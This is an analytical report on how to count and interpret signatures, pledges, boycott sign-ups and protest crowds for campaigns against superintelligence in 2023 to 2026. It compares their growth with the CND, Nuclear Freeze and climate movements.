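In July 2026, the website for the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Statement on Superintelligence* still displayed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by Ekō. FLI's list of letters had shown 134,015 since at least 12 February. The smaller figure is most likely an old count, because it lies between the totals for 1 November and 1 December 2025. At November's average pace, the total would have passed 71,390 in the first week of that month. The larger figure may also include partner petitions that the smaller one leaves out.

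The larger figure has probably stopped updating too. The Future of Life Institute's list showed exactly 134,015 signatures in February, June and August 2026, but a public form for a well-known statement would normally attract at least a few more in six months. The true total may therefore be higher, and the unchanged count is not evidence that interest disappeared in 2026.

### False, duplicate and merged signatures

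Somebody shared the 2023 letter on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and pranksters added names. Pirate Wires reported that the early list included Altman, Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule, and FLI's Anthony Aguirre confirmed to the outlet that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing The Guardian, also lists the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, who publicly rejected the letter.

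A few prank signatures barely change a total of 30,000, but they can discredit a claim of support from eminent people. Altman's name would have meant that the head of OpenAI wanted to halt his own company's work. Thousands of automated sign-ups would inflate the total without changing the famous names. FLI stated in its FAQs that the signatories "on top of the list are genuine", which addressed the problem of fake famous names but not that of automated sign-ups.

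FLI's current procedure partly addresses both problems. Signers confirm an email address, software filters out spam and duplicates, and a staff member reviews each entry before publication. FLI reserves the label "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have announced their signature in public. An email confirmation shows only that someone controls the address, so a person with two addresses may be able to sign twice. Job titles are even harder to check. In its FAQs, FLI counted over 1,800 CEOs among the signers of the 2023 letter, but the owner of a one-person company can also use that title.

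Merging petitions also risks counting people twice. On the day of the 2025 launch, plex wrote in *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) that Ekō's form seemed to have fewer checks and that its signatures appeared to go into the main total. Ekō's 5,000 signatures made up 7% of the 71,390 total. Unless the two organisations compared their lists, anyone who used both forms was counted twice. Publishing the two totals separately would let readers decide how much weight to give each.

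Counting the organisations that endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration requires similar care. The list of endorsers beside the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes the French Center for AI Safety, AI Safety UAE and the Transparency Coalition twice each, and one entry under "Organizations" is "Self". Counting the lines would overstate the number of organisations and give a one-person consultancy the same weight as the American Federation of Teachers.

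### Petitions that collect addresses

Signing ControlAI's petition also subscribes people to updates, as does signing the declaration that feeds Ekō's mailing list. ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* lists more than 200,000 signers, the same round figure as for the group's mailing list, so the two figures probably count mostly the same people. Reporting them as separate achievements would probably count most of these sign-ups twice.

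About 55,000 people signed FLI's 2025 statement in November, but the advertised readership of FLI's newsletter rose only from "60,000+" to "65,000+". Even allowing for rounding, most of the new signers cannot have joined the newsletter.

Collecting contact details can also make a petition more useful to lawmakers. Team Human asks signers of *#TeamHuman* for a postcode so that it can send each signature to the signer's representative. A lawmaker can then see how many signers live in the district, rather than only a worldwide total.

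Petitions without an organisation behind them can attract very few signatures. A petition by Simon Guy Woolley on the British Parliament's official site, calling for a global agreement banning superintelligence, had 63 signatures in June 2026. ControlAI had about 50,000 British subscribers around that time, some of whom would presumably have signed if they had been sent the link. The gap is mostly evidence of how much promotion each received.

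### A conditional pledge to march

A pledge is a promise to do something later, so it can be better evidence of commitment than a signature if keeping it would take time or money. Visitors to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page linked to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge. This condition helps people who would cross the country for a huge march but not for a small one.

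The march had 711 pledges in early 2026, when the page's designer appealed for more in Raemon (2026), *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*. He hoped to pass 1,000 because he thought visitors might then start to believe the march could happen. By 31 May it had 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target, and 1,896 people had asked to be notified. The organisers had not yet made a serious push, so the small total may reflect limited promotion as well as limited enthusiasm.

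The condition also makes pledging cheap while the total is far below the target. If the trip would cost someone $600 and they see a 1% chance of the march taking place, the expected cost of pledging is $6. Pledges made after the total had reached 90,000 would be much stronger evidence, because those people would expect to have to travel.

Raemon acknowledged that most people who pledge probably mean they would make a good-faith effort to attend. One commenter thought that, even with a month's notice, they could attend on fewer than half of all possible dates. Another had entered their name and email address twice and did not know whether the page had counted both. The organisers have not yet called the march, so the share of pledgers who would turn up is unknown.

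### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT asks people to stop using ChatGPT. It began after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife donated millions of dollars to a political group supporting Trump, and grew rapidly when OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War in February 2026. Its organisers want OpenAI's executives to stop such donations and the company to refuse mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. They say they are not against AI, so their supporters do not belong in a count of people who want a pause.

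QuitGPT's organisers initially counted 17,000 sign-ups, according to Analytics Insight's *AI Outrage Sparks 'QuitGPT' Movement as Users Ditch ChatGPT Paid Plans*. The count had passed 1.5 million by 2 March, according to Farrant (2026) in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and later reached 4.5 million. But these totals combine very different acts. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the campaign's website offered several boxes to tick, only one of which meant cancelling a subscription. The organisers also count shares on social media, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

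In Psst.org's *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, about 4% of the 4.5 million people they said had joined. Psst.org had not verified either figure. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* had earlier reported 1.5 million cancelled subscriptions, possibly by confusing cancellations with the campaign's previous total for all actions.

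App data offer a partial check. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, found that American uninstalls rose 295% on 28 February, about half the "almost 600%" the organisers cite. Daily American users fell only 2% from the previous week. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and many of those who left may have been reacting to the news without having heard of QuitGPT.

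OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that consumer use grew over the quarter as a whole. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported more than 900 million weekly users, so even 200,000 cancellations would be hard to see in the total, though they would matter more among the much smaller number who pay. To find out how many people kept their pledge, the organisers could ask a random sample for proof of cancellation, then ask the same people three months later whether they had resubscribed.

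## Counting protesters and estimating growth

Joining a march takes more effort than signing a statement, but attendance figures are rougher because nobody has a list of everyone who came. Estimates of the crowd at one London march in February 2026 range from 100 people to "thousands". Growth rates calculated from such figures are just as uncertain.

### The London march of 28 February 2026

PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and several smaller groups marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) announced the same day that more than 300 people had taken part, while MIT Technology Review reported a couple of hundred. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), an unsympathetic column, described a group of 100 at the opening rally. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* cited the organisers' figure of up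 to 500. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a post by one of the group's media volunteers, gave the turnout as "thousands".

Most of these figures are compatible, because they cover different times. Evans's 100 people had gathered before the march set off, and others could join along the way. Transformer reported a peak of about 300 people present at any one time. It attributed the figure of 500 to Pull the Plug, which counted everyone who came during the day, including to an assembly in a church afterwards. "Thousands" is much harder to defend, since even 2,000 would be four times the organisers' highest total. The volunteer describes walking near the front, where it is difficult to judge the length of a march.

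She also met a passer-by who walked alongside the marchers to ask what they wanted. Anyone estimating the day's total attendance needs a rule for whether to count people like him, but including them barely changes a peak count.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK later called the figure of 300 "highly uncertain" because nobody could see the whole crowd from any point on the route. Another marcher also guessed 300, but gave an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500. That range is more informative than the single figures in the press.

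### Ways to count a crowd

The simplest way to count a march is to stand at a narrow point on the route and count everyone who passes. This misses people who join later or leave earlier, so a second counting point helps. Suppose 250 people pass the first point and 280 pass the second, where interviewers find that 75% of marchers had also passed the first. The other 25%, or 70 people, must have joined in between, so at least 250 + 70 = 320 people took part.

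Observers can estimate the size of a stationary crowd by multiplying the area it covers by its density, which is usually the less certain figure. For example, a crowd filling a strip of road 100 metres long and 4 metres wide covers 400 square metres. It contains 200 people if there is one person for every two square metres, and 400 if there is one per square metre. An observer who measures the road perfectly can therefore still be wrong by a factor of two. Sampling only the tightly packed area near the speakers will inflate the total.

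Photographs let other people repeat the count. Marking every head in an overhead photograph gives a good figure for that moment. In photographs taken from the ground, however, banners hide people, and photographers tend to choose the fullest part of a crowd. For a column moving through King's Cross, continuous video from a fixed point would have been more useful than any single photograph.

Police may have cameras, and they have less interest than organisers in reporting a large crowd. However, they estimate crowds mainly to decide how many officers to send, and may prefer an event to look manageable. Police figures are also scarce for AI protests. Mills reported that the Metropolitan Police monitored a London march in December 2026 and had made no arrests by mid-afternoon, but gave no police estimate of the crowd. Without police figures, the remaining sources are organisers and journalists,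 who may be repeating organisers' figures. Organisers don't always choose the highest number available, though. In February, PauseAI published a figure well below Pull the Plug's.

### Registrations and the number who came for a pause

Registrations are easier to count than attendees, but some people who register don't attend. More than 100 people signed up for PauseAI UK's protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025 and about 75 came, an attendance rate of at most 75%.

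The February march's apparently much better turnout rate is misleading because it compares one group's registrations with everybody's attendance. PauseAI's registration page showed 92 people going at one stage and eventually 227, so 300 marchers would be 132% of registrations. But people could also sign up through a separate form, *March Against The Machines*.

PauseAI UK said that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers at the march, so perhaps 150 people came to demand a pause. That would be a plausible 66% of PauseAI's registrations. Applying June's 75% rate gives about 170. Miller considered 150 a slight underestimate, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people supported both. Another marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, which would leave 75 for PauseAI.

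Counting placards would not show how many marchers were mainly worried about extinction, since organisers handed them out at the start. The march's official demand doesn't show this either. PauseAI said in its release that the marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause in public, but several speakers talked about other subjects, including monopoly power and energy use. At the assembly afterwards, three of the six people at one table were mainly worried about extinction and three about something else. This is consistent with an even split, but six people are far too few to settle the question.

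### Protests from 2023 to December 2026

Foot reported that two people, Miller and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended the first PauseAI UK protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) records an international day of PauseAI protests on 21 October that year and announces a protest at Bletchley Park on 1 November. A commenter on PauseAI UK's review of its year put turnout in November 2023 at about 20, probably referring to the Bletchley Park protest.

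Two accounts give similar totals for the San Francisco march in March 2026. *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026) reports nearly 200 people, while *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, by one of the speakers, suggests roughly 150.

*Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, published by the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, reported close to 1,000 people at the London march on 21 November 2026, and Mills reported around 1,000. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both figures could have come from PauseAI. The evidence for 5 December is better. Royle (2026) interviewed marchers for *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, published in Socialist Worker, a newspaper that supported the demonstration and had no obvious reason to understate its size.

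| Date | Protest | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK, Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Foot |
| November 2023 | PauseAI, Britain | About 20 | Comment on PauseAI UK's review |
| May 2024 | PauseAI, London | About 20 | Comment on PauseAI UK's review |
| June 2025 | PauseAI UK, Google DeepMind, London | A few dozen; about 75 | Transformer; comment on PauseAI UK's review |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at peak | Transformer |
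| Early March 2026 | Protest over OpenAI's military deal, San Francisco | About three dozen | Platformer |
| 21 March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Roughly 150 to nearly 200 | *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*; Dada |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez, for the television station KTVU |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's national walkout | About two dozen in San Francisco | KQED |
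| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK, London | About 1,000 | CiudadCCS; Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | Hundreds | Royle; Mills |

Such a table makes the walkout easy to underrate. It took place across 50 American cities and college campuses, so the national total may have been much larger than the two dozen people outside OpenAI. There is no reason to think San Francisco's turnout was typical, so multiplying 24 by 50 to get 1,200 would not give a reliable estimate.

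### The doubling-time formula

Campaigners often describe growth by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially at a steady rate. With two counts, N1 and N2, the formula is:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 ÷ ln(N2 ÷ N1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. If a protest grows from 100 people to 400 in ten months, it has doubled twice, and the formula gives a doubling time of five months. If the two counts are equal, ln(N2 ÷ N1) is zero and there is no doubling time. If the second count is smaller, the result is negative, and its absolute value is the halving time.

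The formula fits any two points perfectly, so the result is not evidence that growth was exponential. Checking whether the growth rate held steady requires at least three counts, and preferably many more when they are as rough as these.

### PauseAI UK's claim of seven months

PauseAI UK wrote in spring 2026 that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months. A commenter replied that the numbers of people specifically demanding a pause were more like 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, which is not clearly exponential.

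Growth from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026, about 28 months later, gives a doubling time of 7.2 months, almost exactly what PauseAI UK claimed. With a final count of 150, the doubling time is 9.6 months. The seven-month figure therefore depends on crediting PauseAI with everyone at a joint march.

Growth was also uneven. Turnout was flat between November 2023 and May 2024, and a protest in February 2025 was unexpectedly small. This contradicts Miller's statement in the February 2026 press release that "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last". Miller explained that he had been busy and had put far less work into organising the February 2025 protest. He wrote that attendance is always strongly correlated with the work that goes into a protest, which is a good reason to doubt that turnout depends only on public concern.

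Some of the 75 people at the June 2025 protest outside DeepMind may have been visitors who would not normally attend a London protest. PauseAI held its first conference in London that month, with around 60 volunteers from several countries, and PauseAI UK says it has used conferences to recruit for protests held at about the same time.

Miller accepted the commenter's criticisms as "basically valid". He said he had meant the seven-month figure only to show that the protests were growing at an accelerating rate, not to be taken seriously as a specific number. The growth is clear, but the acceleration is doubtful because it depends on disputed turnout counts. If turnout was 20 in May 2024, 75 in June 2025 and 150 in February 2026, growth slowed, with the doubling time lengthening from about seven months to eight. If turnout in February 2026 was 300 instead, the second doubling time was four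 months and growth accelerated. Growth also accelerated if the February 2026 figure was 150 but the June 2025 figure was the commenter's 40, which is only 35 people lower. The second doubling time is then about four months.

The first protest, in 2023, is a poor baseline because only two people attended, so one more would have increased attendance by 50%. Measuring from that protest to the 300 people in February 2026 would make growth look far more impressive, with a doubling time of a little over four months.

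### From February to November 2026

The next large PauseAI UK march came nearly nine months later. Assuming that 1,000 people attended, the doubling time depends mostly on which February figure one uses:

| February figure | What it counts | Doubling time to November |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | People at the opening rally | 2.6 months |
| 150 | People who came to demand a pause | 3.2 months |
| 300 | Peak attendance | 5.0 months |
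| 500 | Everyone who came during the day | 8.7 months |

The first and last rows compare different kinds of count, because the November figure is presumably neither an early count nor a whole-day total. Choosing between doubling times of five months and about three is harder. PauseAI UK organised the November march and made a pause its central demand, so most of the crowd probably supported one. In that case, 150 is the fairer base for measuring support for a pause, and 300 for measuring the size of AI protests generally. The November total is also approximate. If the true figure was 800, the doubling time from 300 would be 6.2 months.

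None of these rates should be treated as a steady trend, because two counts aren't enough to distinguish steady growth from months of little change followed by a sudden jump. In September, between the two marches, Jacob Coxon issued a public warning after leaving Anthropic, and Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. If the earlier seven-month trend had continued, the November march would have drawn about 710 people from a base of 300, or about 360 from a base of 150. The actual crowd was larger than either figure, though counting errors could explain much of the gap from 710.

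Small differences in doubling time greatly change a forecast. PauseAI UK has sketched a scenario in which a serious AI accident leads to a march of one million people. Growing from 1,000 to a million takes about ten doublings. Without an accident, attendance would reach a million in the summer of 2029 if it doubled every 3.2 months, in early 2031 if it doubled every five months, and in the autumn of 2032 if it doubled every seven. These dates hold only if growth never slows, which becomes less plausible as a movement runs out of people who are easy to recruit.

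### Why record crowds exaggerate growth

Organisers and journalists pay most attention to the largest protests, and record attendance can only go up. If six successive protests attract 80, 50, 110, 40, 140 and 30 people, the record rises from 80 to 110 and then 140, an increase of 75%. But average attendance falls from 80 for the first three protests to 70 for the last three.

Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 people in San Francisco in March 2026 and about two dozen in September. Applied to these counts, the formula gives a halving time of about two months, yet London's largest march more than tripled in size over the same period. Neither city reliably represents the whole movement. The March event in San Francisco was a Saturday march, while the September rally took place on a Thursday outside a conference, so the fall in attendance may be weak evidence about support.

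Missing figures make the bias worse. Foot's account of PauseAI UK's Downing Street protest in September 2026 gives no turnout, and small weekday protests may get no coverage. A table compiled from news reports will therefore overrepresent large protests.

Whether a protest counts as the largest also depends on which protests it is compared with. PauseAI called the February march the largest to focus specifically on AI. The speaker in San Francisco claimed only that the march there was the largest AI safety protest in the US, and supposed that protests against data centres had been larger. Platformer reported that 200 people had marched on Virginia's state capital over data centres a month earlier, about as many as joined the San Francisco march.

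A fairer measure would be the total attendance across all the protests one organisation holds in a year, reported with the number of protests. Attendance at an annual march held in the same city, on the same day of the week and with the same demand would be better still.

### Who attends and how they hear about it

Most evidence about who attends these protests comes from observers' impressions. The San Francisco speaker thought that virtually everyone there knew someone else attending, even though the organisers had handed out flyers. *You should come to the AI protest*, which was aimed at effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), also appealed to friendship, promising that "all of your coolest friends will be there". Recruitment through friends can produce exponential growth for a while, since each newcomer can invite others, but growth slows once most of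 the people they know have been asked.

The speaker also thought that most of the San Francisco marchers believed AI was quite likely to kill everyone, and that few of them had come to earlier protests. Scott Alexander estimated that half the participants at a Stop the AI Race protest came from groups opposed to data centres. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different events. A clear demand can also attract people. Sloan, who joined a later Stop the AI Race march, praised the group for having an objective that companies could meet.

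London's crowds seem to have been more varied. Transformer's reporter expected the February marchers to be talking about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the ones he asked had not been following it. He concluded that the invitation had reached well beyond people who keep up with AI news. CiudadCCS described most of the November marchers as young.

In December, 35 people came by coach from north Devon, where they are fighting plans for a data centre. If 400 people marched that day, one local campaign supplied almost 9% of them. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* offered pay-what-you-can buses, which makes it easier to come from far away. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, and called for democratic oversight and regulation. The December crowd therefore doesn't belong in a series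 of marches for a pause, though some marchers surely wanted one.

A short survey would be much better than guessing. Interviewers could approach every third person in a march, record how many refuse, and ask what brought them, who invited them and whether they had protested about AI before. In a crowd of 300, about 100 completed interviews would measure the share who came mainly for a pause to within roughly ten percentage points, if the people who refused were similar to those who answered. That would have been precise enough to tell whether PauseAI's supporters made up a quarter or half of the February march.

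## Comparing growth with early anti-nuclear and climate movements

PauseAI UK's largest protest drew about 1,000 people in November 2026, three and a half years after PauseAI began. That turnout can be compared with the movements against nuclear weapons and climate change because they also asked governments to restrain a danger before the worst had happened. They grew far faster, but most of them could draw on networks that PauseAI lacks, and people remember them partly because they grew.

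### Making the comparison fair

To compare growth fairly, researchers should count months from each movement's founding. The best-known British anti-nuclear crowd gathered in Hyde Park in October 1983, when the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) was 25 years old, so comparing it with a group founded in 2023 would be unfair.

Founding dates can also mislead. CND held its first public meeting on 17 February 1958, but it had absorbed an existing committee against nuclear tests, along with the committee's organiser, Peggy Duff. The master's thesis *Cycles of Protest in the Post-War British Peace Movement* (Morrison, 1986) describes an even earlier Labour Party campaign, which was set up in 1954 and collected half a million signatures. If the movement is dated from 1954, CND's first march came four years after it began instead of two months.

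The comparison should also use the same measure for every movement. CND had no national membership until 1967, the climate strikers had no membership at all, and Extinction Rebellion counted local groups. The closest to a common measure is the largest crowd at one event or on one day. Dividing that by the national population adjusts for Britain's growth from about 52 million people in 1960 to about 69 million now.

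Failed movements are the hardest to include because few people write their histories. Suppose 200 campaigns each draw fewer than 1,000 people in their third year, and four of them later fill Hyde Park. Someone who reads only about those four will learn that large movements start small, but not that a campaign of that size has only a 2% chance of growing so large. The movements described here all became famous, so their figures are evidence of how fast a protest movement can grow, but not of how often movements grow that fast.

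### CND's first marches

The Direct Action Committee, a small pacifist group, organised the first march to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Aldermaston at Easter 1958, with CND's support. The organisers expected about 300 people. According to CND's own history, around 4,000 set out from London and around 8,000 gathered at the end.

Police reports support the higher figure. The Home Secretary's note to the prime minister (Butler, 1958, *Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament*) lists just under 3,500 marchers at the gates, about 3,000 interested spectators and about 1,500 people from the Newbury side, or about 8,000 in total. But only 600 to 700 people walked on the two middle days. The event was eight times as large as PauseAI UK's November march if all 8,000 count as marchers, but smaller if only those who walked on the middle days do.

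Later marches ran from Aldermaston to London and ended in much bigger rallies. CND estimates that the final rally drew 20,000 people in 1959 and up to 100,000 in 1960. The marches of 1961 and 1962 drew about 150,000 each. These totals are rough. A contemporary account published by New Statesman (2026) gives 40,000 as "the most conservative estimate" for one Easter Monday rally, or roughly one in every thousand Britons.

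Shortly before this growth, Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and in November 1957 the writer J. B. Priestley had published an article against British nuclear weapons that drew many letters of support. The communist-influenced British Peace Committee already had local groups and urged them to back CND. John Cox, a later chair of CND, considered this one reason for the high turnout in 1958.

The Labour Party, then in opposition, voted for unilateral nuclear disarmament in 1960 but reversed the decision a year later. In 1963 several governments signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, one of the original aims of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), and support for CND then dwindled. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had not helped CND. Six months after the crisis, a Gallup poll found public concern about nuclear weapons at its lowest since 1957.

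### CND's revival, 1979 to 1984

CND had between 2,000 and 3,300 national members in every year from 1968 to 1978. In December 1979 NATO decided to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in western Europe, with some of the cruise missiles going to Britain. Hudson, a former general secretary of CND, reports that national membership rose from 4,267 in 1979 to 90,000 in 1984, a doubling time of about 14 months.

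Membership grew from about 9,000 in 1980 to 20,000 in 1981 and 50,000 in 1982, doubling every nine months at its fastest. By 1983–84 the doubling time had lengthened to almost four years. PauseAI UK claims a doubling time of seven months, which is shorter than either, but its growth started from about 20 protesters.

Hudson reports that crowds at the London rallies also grew, from over 80,000 people in October 1980 to about 250,000 in October 1981 and 400,000 in October 1983. LSE, whose archive covers the peace movement, puts the 1983 crowd at about 300,000.

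Morrison argues that both of CND's waves needed a catalytic event, a public already inclined to care, and an organisation that gave people enough in return for taking part. Hudson likewise gives the organisers a rather modest role, describing a "spontaneous upsurge" of local groups to which CND contributed knowledge, a public voice and direction. Bruce Kent, who ran CND at the time, recalled two small office rooms jammed with volunteers and a membership graph that outgrew the wall and continued across the ceiling.

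Public support for unilateral disarmament did not rise as CND recruited a growing share of the minority who favoured it. Support fell from 31% in September 1982 to 21% in January 1983, while CND was expanding, and over the longer run it stayed at around one in four.

The missiles arrived in November 1983, weeks after the largest march. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish the whole class of weapons, and by 1991 the cruise missiles had left the British base at Greenham Common. Hudson calls this a triumph for popular protest. Bromley and Rosenberg, in *After Exterminism*, accept that the treaty met the movement's central demand but find the movement's part in it ambiguous. Any estimate of CND's effect has to allow for Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted disarmament himself.

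### The US Nuclear Freeze campaign

The American defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She and three peace organisations published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, follows the campaign from there:

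- In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns that voted on a freeze in western Massachusetts approved it.
- In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings did the same.
- On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people rallied in New York. The International Disarmament Institute gives a range of 750,000 to one million.
- In autumn 1982, freeze proposals won in nine of the ten states that voted on them. Together with local ballots, these votes covered about a third of the American electorate.

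The campaign had collected more than 2.3 million signatures by the time it delivered its petitions to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

The International Disarmament Institute dates the rapid growth to the period after November 1980. The Massachusetts towns voted in the same election that made Ronald Reagan president. Activists had a successful ballot campaign to copy and Reagan's promise of higher military spending to oppose, which makes it hard to separate the effects of organising from those of events.

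The Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979 is a weaker candidate. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* traces the movement back to resistance to nuclear power in the 1970s, so the accident may well have added recruits. But Forsberg had been speaking to peace groups since 1975, and the organisations that joined her were already campaigning to halt American nuclear weapons production.

The nuclear freeze campaign relied heavily on organisations. The Foreign Policy Association credits "a small coterie of dedicated organizers", and Wittner describes how they tried to make the campaign look mainstream, for example by putting its headquarters in St Louis instead of on the East Coast. The Roman Catholic Church, most of the large Protestant denominations and 25 national labour unions endorsed the freeze. A church can take a resolution to thousands of congregations within weeks. No AI group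 had comparable institutional support in its first three years, although unions helped launch Irreplaceable in August 2026.

The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in spring 1983, and the Senate defeated one. In polls that year, 72% of Americans on average supported a freeze, yet voters re-elected Reagan in 1984, and his government never negotiated one. Many supporters evidently cared more about other issues. The freeze campaign faded and merged with another peace group in 1987.

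Wittner nevertheless counts the freeze campaign a success. His best evidence is that Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told him the administration had made "a huge effort" against the freeze, with a group that drew in the CIA, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officials rarely organise on that scale against a campaign they think harmless. Wittner's further claim, that the movement helped bring about the arms treaties of the following decade, is less secure because it rests partly on Gorbachev's praise for antiwar groups, which he had reasons to flatter.

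### School strikes and Extinction Rebellion

Greta Thunberg, then 15, began a solo school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. Seven months later, on 15 March 2019, strikes by the movement that became Fridays for Future drew more than 1.6 million people, according to *Protest for a future* (Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues, 2019). *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) gives over two million for March and over seven million for September 2019. Growth from either March figure to the September figure implies a doubling time of about three months.

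In October 2018 the United Nations' climate panel published a report on the consequences of 1.5°C of warming, which gave campaigners a deadline of 2030 for halving emissions. The report and widespread coverage of Thunberg both came shortly before the school strikes grew fastest. EBSCO's reference article credits her example. Schools probably helped too, since pupils see one another every day and notice when classmates walk out.

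Local conditions seem to have mattered as much as the news. On their site, Global Climate Strike, the organisers estimated turnout on 20 September 2019 at 1.4 million in Germany, 400,000 in Britain and 30,000 in Poland. Per head, Germany's turnout was about 20 times that of neighbouring Poland. The counts are incomplete, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between countries where people could read the same report and watch the same speeches.

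Extinction Rebellion launched in Britain at the end of October 2018 and had over 485 local groups in more than 60 countries about a year later. Local groups can vary widely in size, so this count measures geographic spread rather than membership. Policy responses to the climate movement were numerous but often symbolic. Matthews, a participant in Extinction Rebellion, counts 1,732 jurisdictions that had declared a climate emergency by June 2020 and notes that both academics and activists have criticised such declarations.

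### The movements at the same age

The table shows the crowd size at the event closest to each anniversary, with attendance per million people in the country in brackets. Most of the events fall within three months of the anniversary.

| Movement and start of the clock | About 12 months | About 24 months | About 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CND, February 1958 | 20,000 (380) | Up to 100,000 (1,900) | About 150,000 (2,800) |
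| CND's revival, December 1979 | Over 80,000 (1,400) | About 250,000 (4,400) | 300,000 to 400,000, at 46 months (5,300 to 7,100) |
| US Freeze, April 1980 | First national conference; no mass rally | 750,000 to 1 million (3,200 to 4,300) | House passes a freeze resolution; no comparable rally |
| Fridays for Future in Britain, August 2018 | 400,000 (6,000) | Pandemic | Pandemic |
| Extinction Rebellion, October 2018 | Over 485 local groups worldwide | Pandemic | No comparable figure |
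| PauseAI in Britain, May 2023 | About 20 (0.3) | About 75 (1) | About 300 (4) |

The British school strikes took place in many towns at once, so their total was easier to reach than the same number in one park. CND's revival, which was also not a founding, is in the table only as an example of what a small, established group did after a large event. PauseAI's figure of 300 includes Pull the Plug's supporters at the two groups' joint march.

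The gap remains large after each of these adjustments. Two years after each group was founded, CND's rally was more than a thousand times the size of PauseAI's protest relative to population. PauseAI UK's 1,000 marchers in November 2026 were about 14 per million Britons, while the crowd at the end of the first Aldermaston march, when CND was less than two months old, was about 150 per million. The two marches were similar in size relative to population only if we count just the 600 to 700 people who walked on the middle days in 1958, and they were on a four-day march of 52 miles.

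### The 3.5 per cent figure

Campaigners sometimes use a different standard, which is that 3.5% of a population must join a movement for it to win. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who worked with Maria Stephan to assemble data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part had succeeded, and popularized the finding in a 2013 talk.

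The definitions are narrow. The Commons Social Change Library explains that the campaigns sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win territorial independence. A campaign counted as successful if it fully achieved its aim within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Participation means the number of people observed at a single peak event, not the total over several years.

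In Britain today, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people. PauseAI UK's November march would have to double in size more than eleven times to bring out that many people on one occasion. Even by the largest estimate, the 1983 Hyde Park demonstration drew only 0.7% of the British population, and the 1982 New York rally drew 0.4% of the US population.

Treating 2.4 million as a target or a guarantee would be a mistake. Matthews, who objects to Extinction Rebellion's use of the figure, points out that the data include no campaign for a change of policy in a liberal democracy, and no nonviolent campaign from Britain or the United States. Chenoweth said in 2016 that "we don't know yet" whether the results would hold for aims such as anti-nuclear policy.

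There are also reasons to expect policy campaigns to differ from campaigns against a regime. A dictator may fall when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. An elected government facing a large march does not depend on soldiers, and can wait for the next election, open a consultation or adopt the demand that is easiest to meet. But a policy campaign asks for much less than the end of a regime, so it might succeed with far fewer people. New Zealand's climate strike of September 2019 drew an estimated 170,000 people, or 3.5% of the population, and Greenpeace's branch there announced that this was enough to change the world. The strike lasted a single day, and Chenoweth's data did not imply that a government would have to respond to it.

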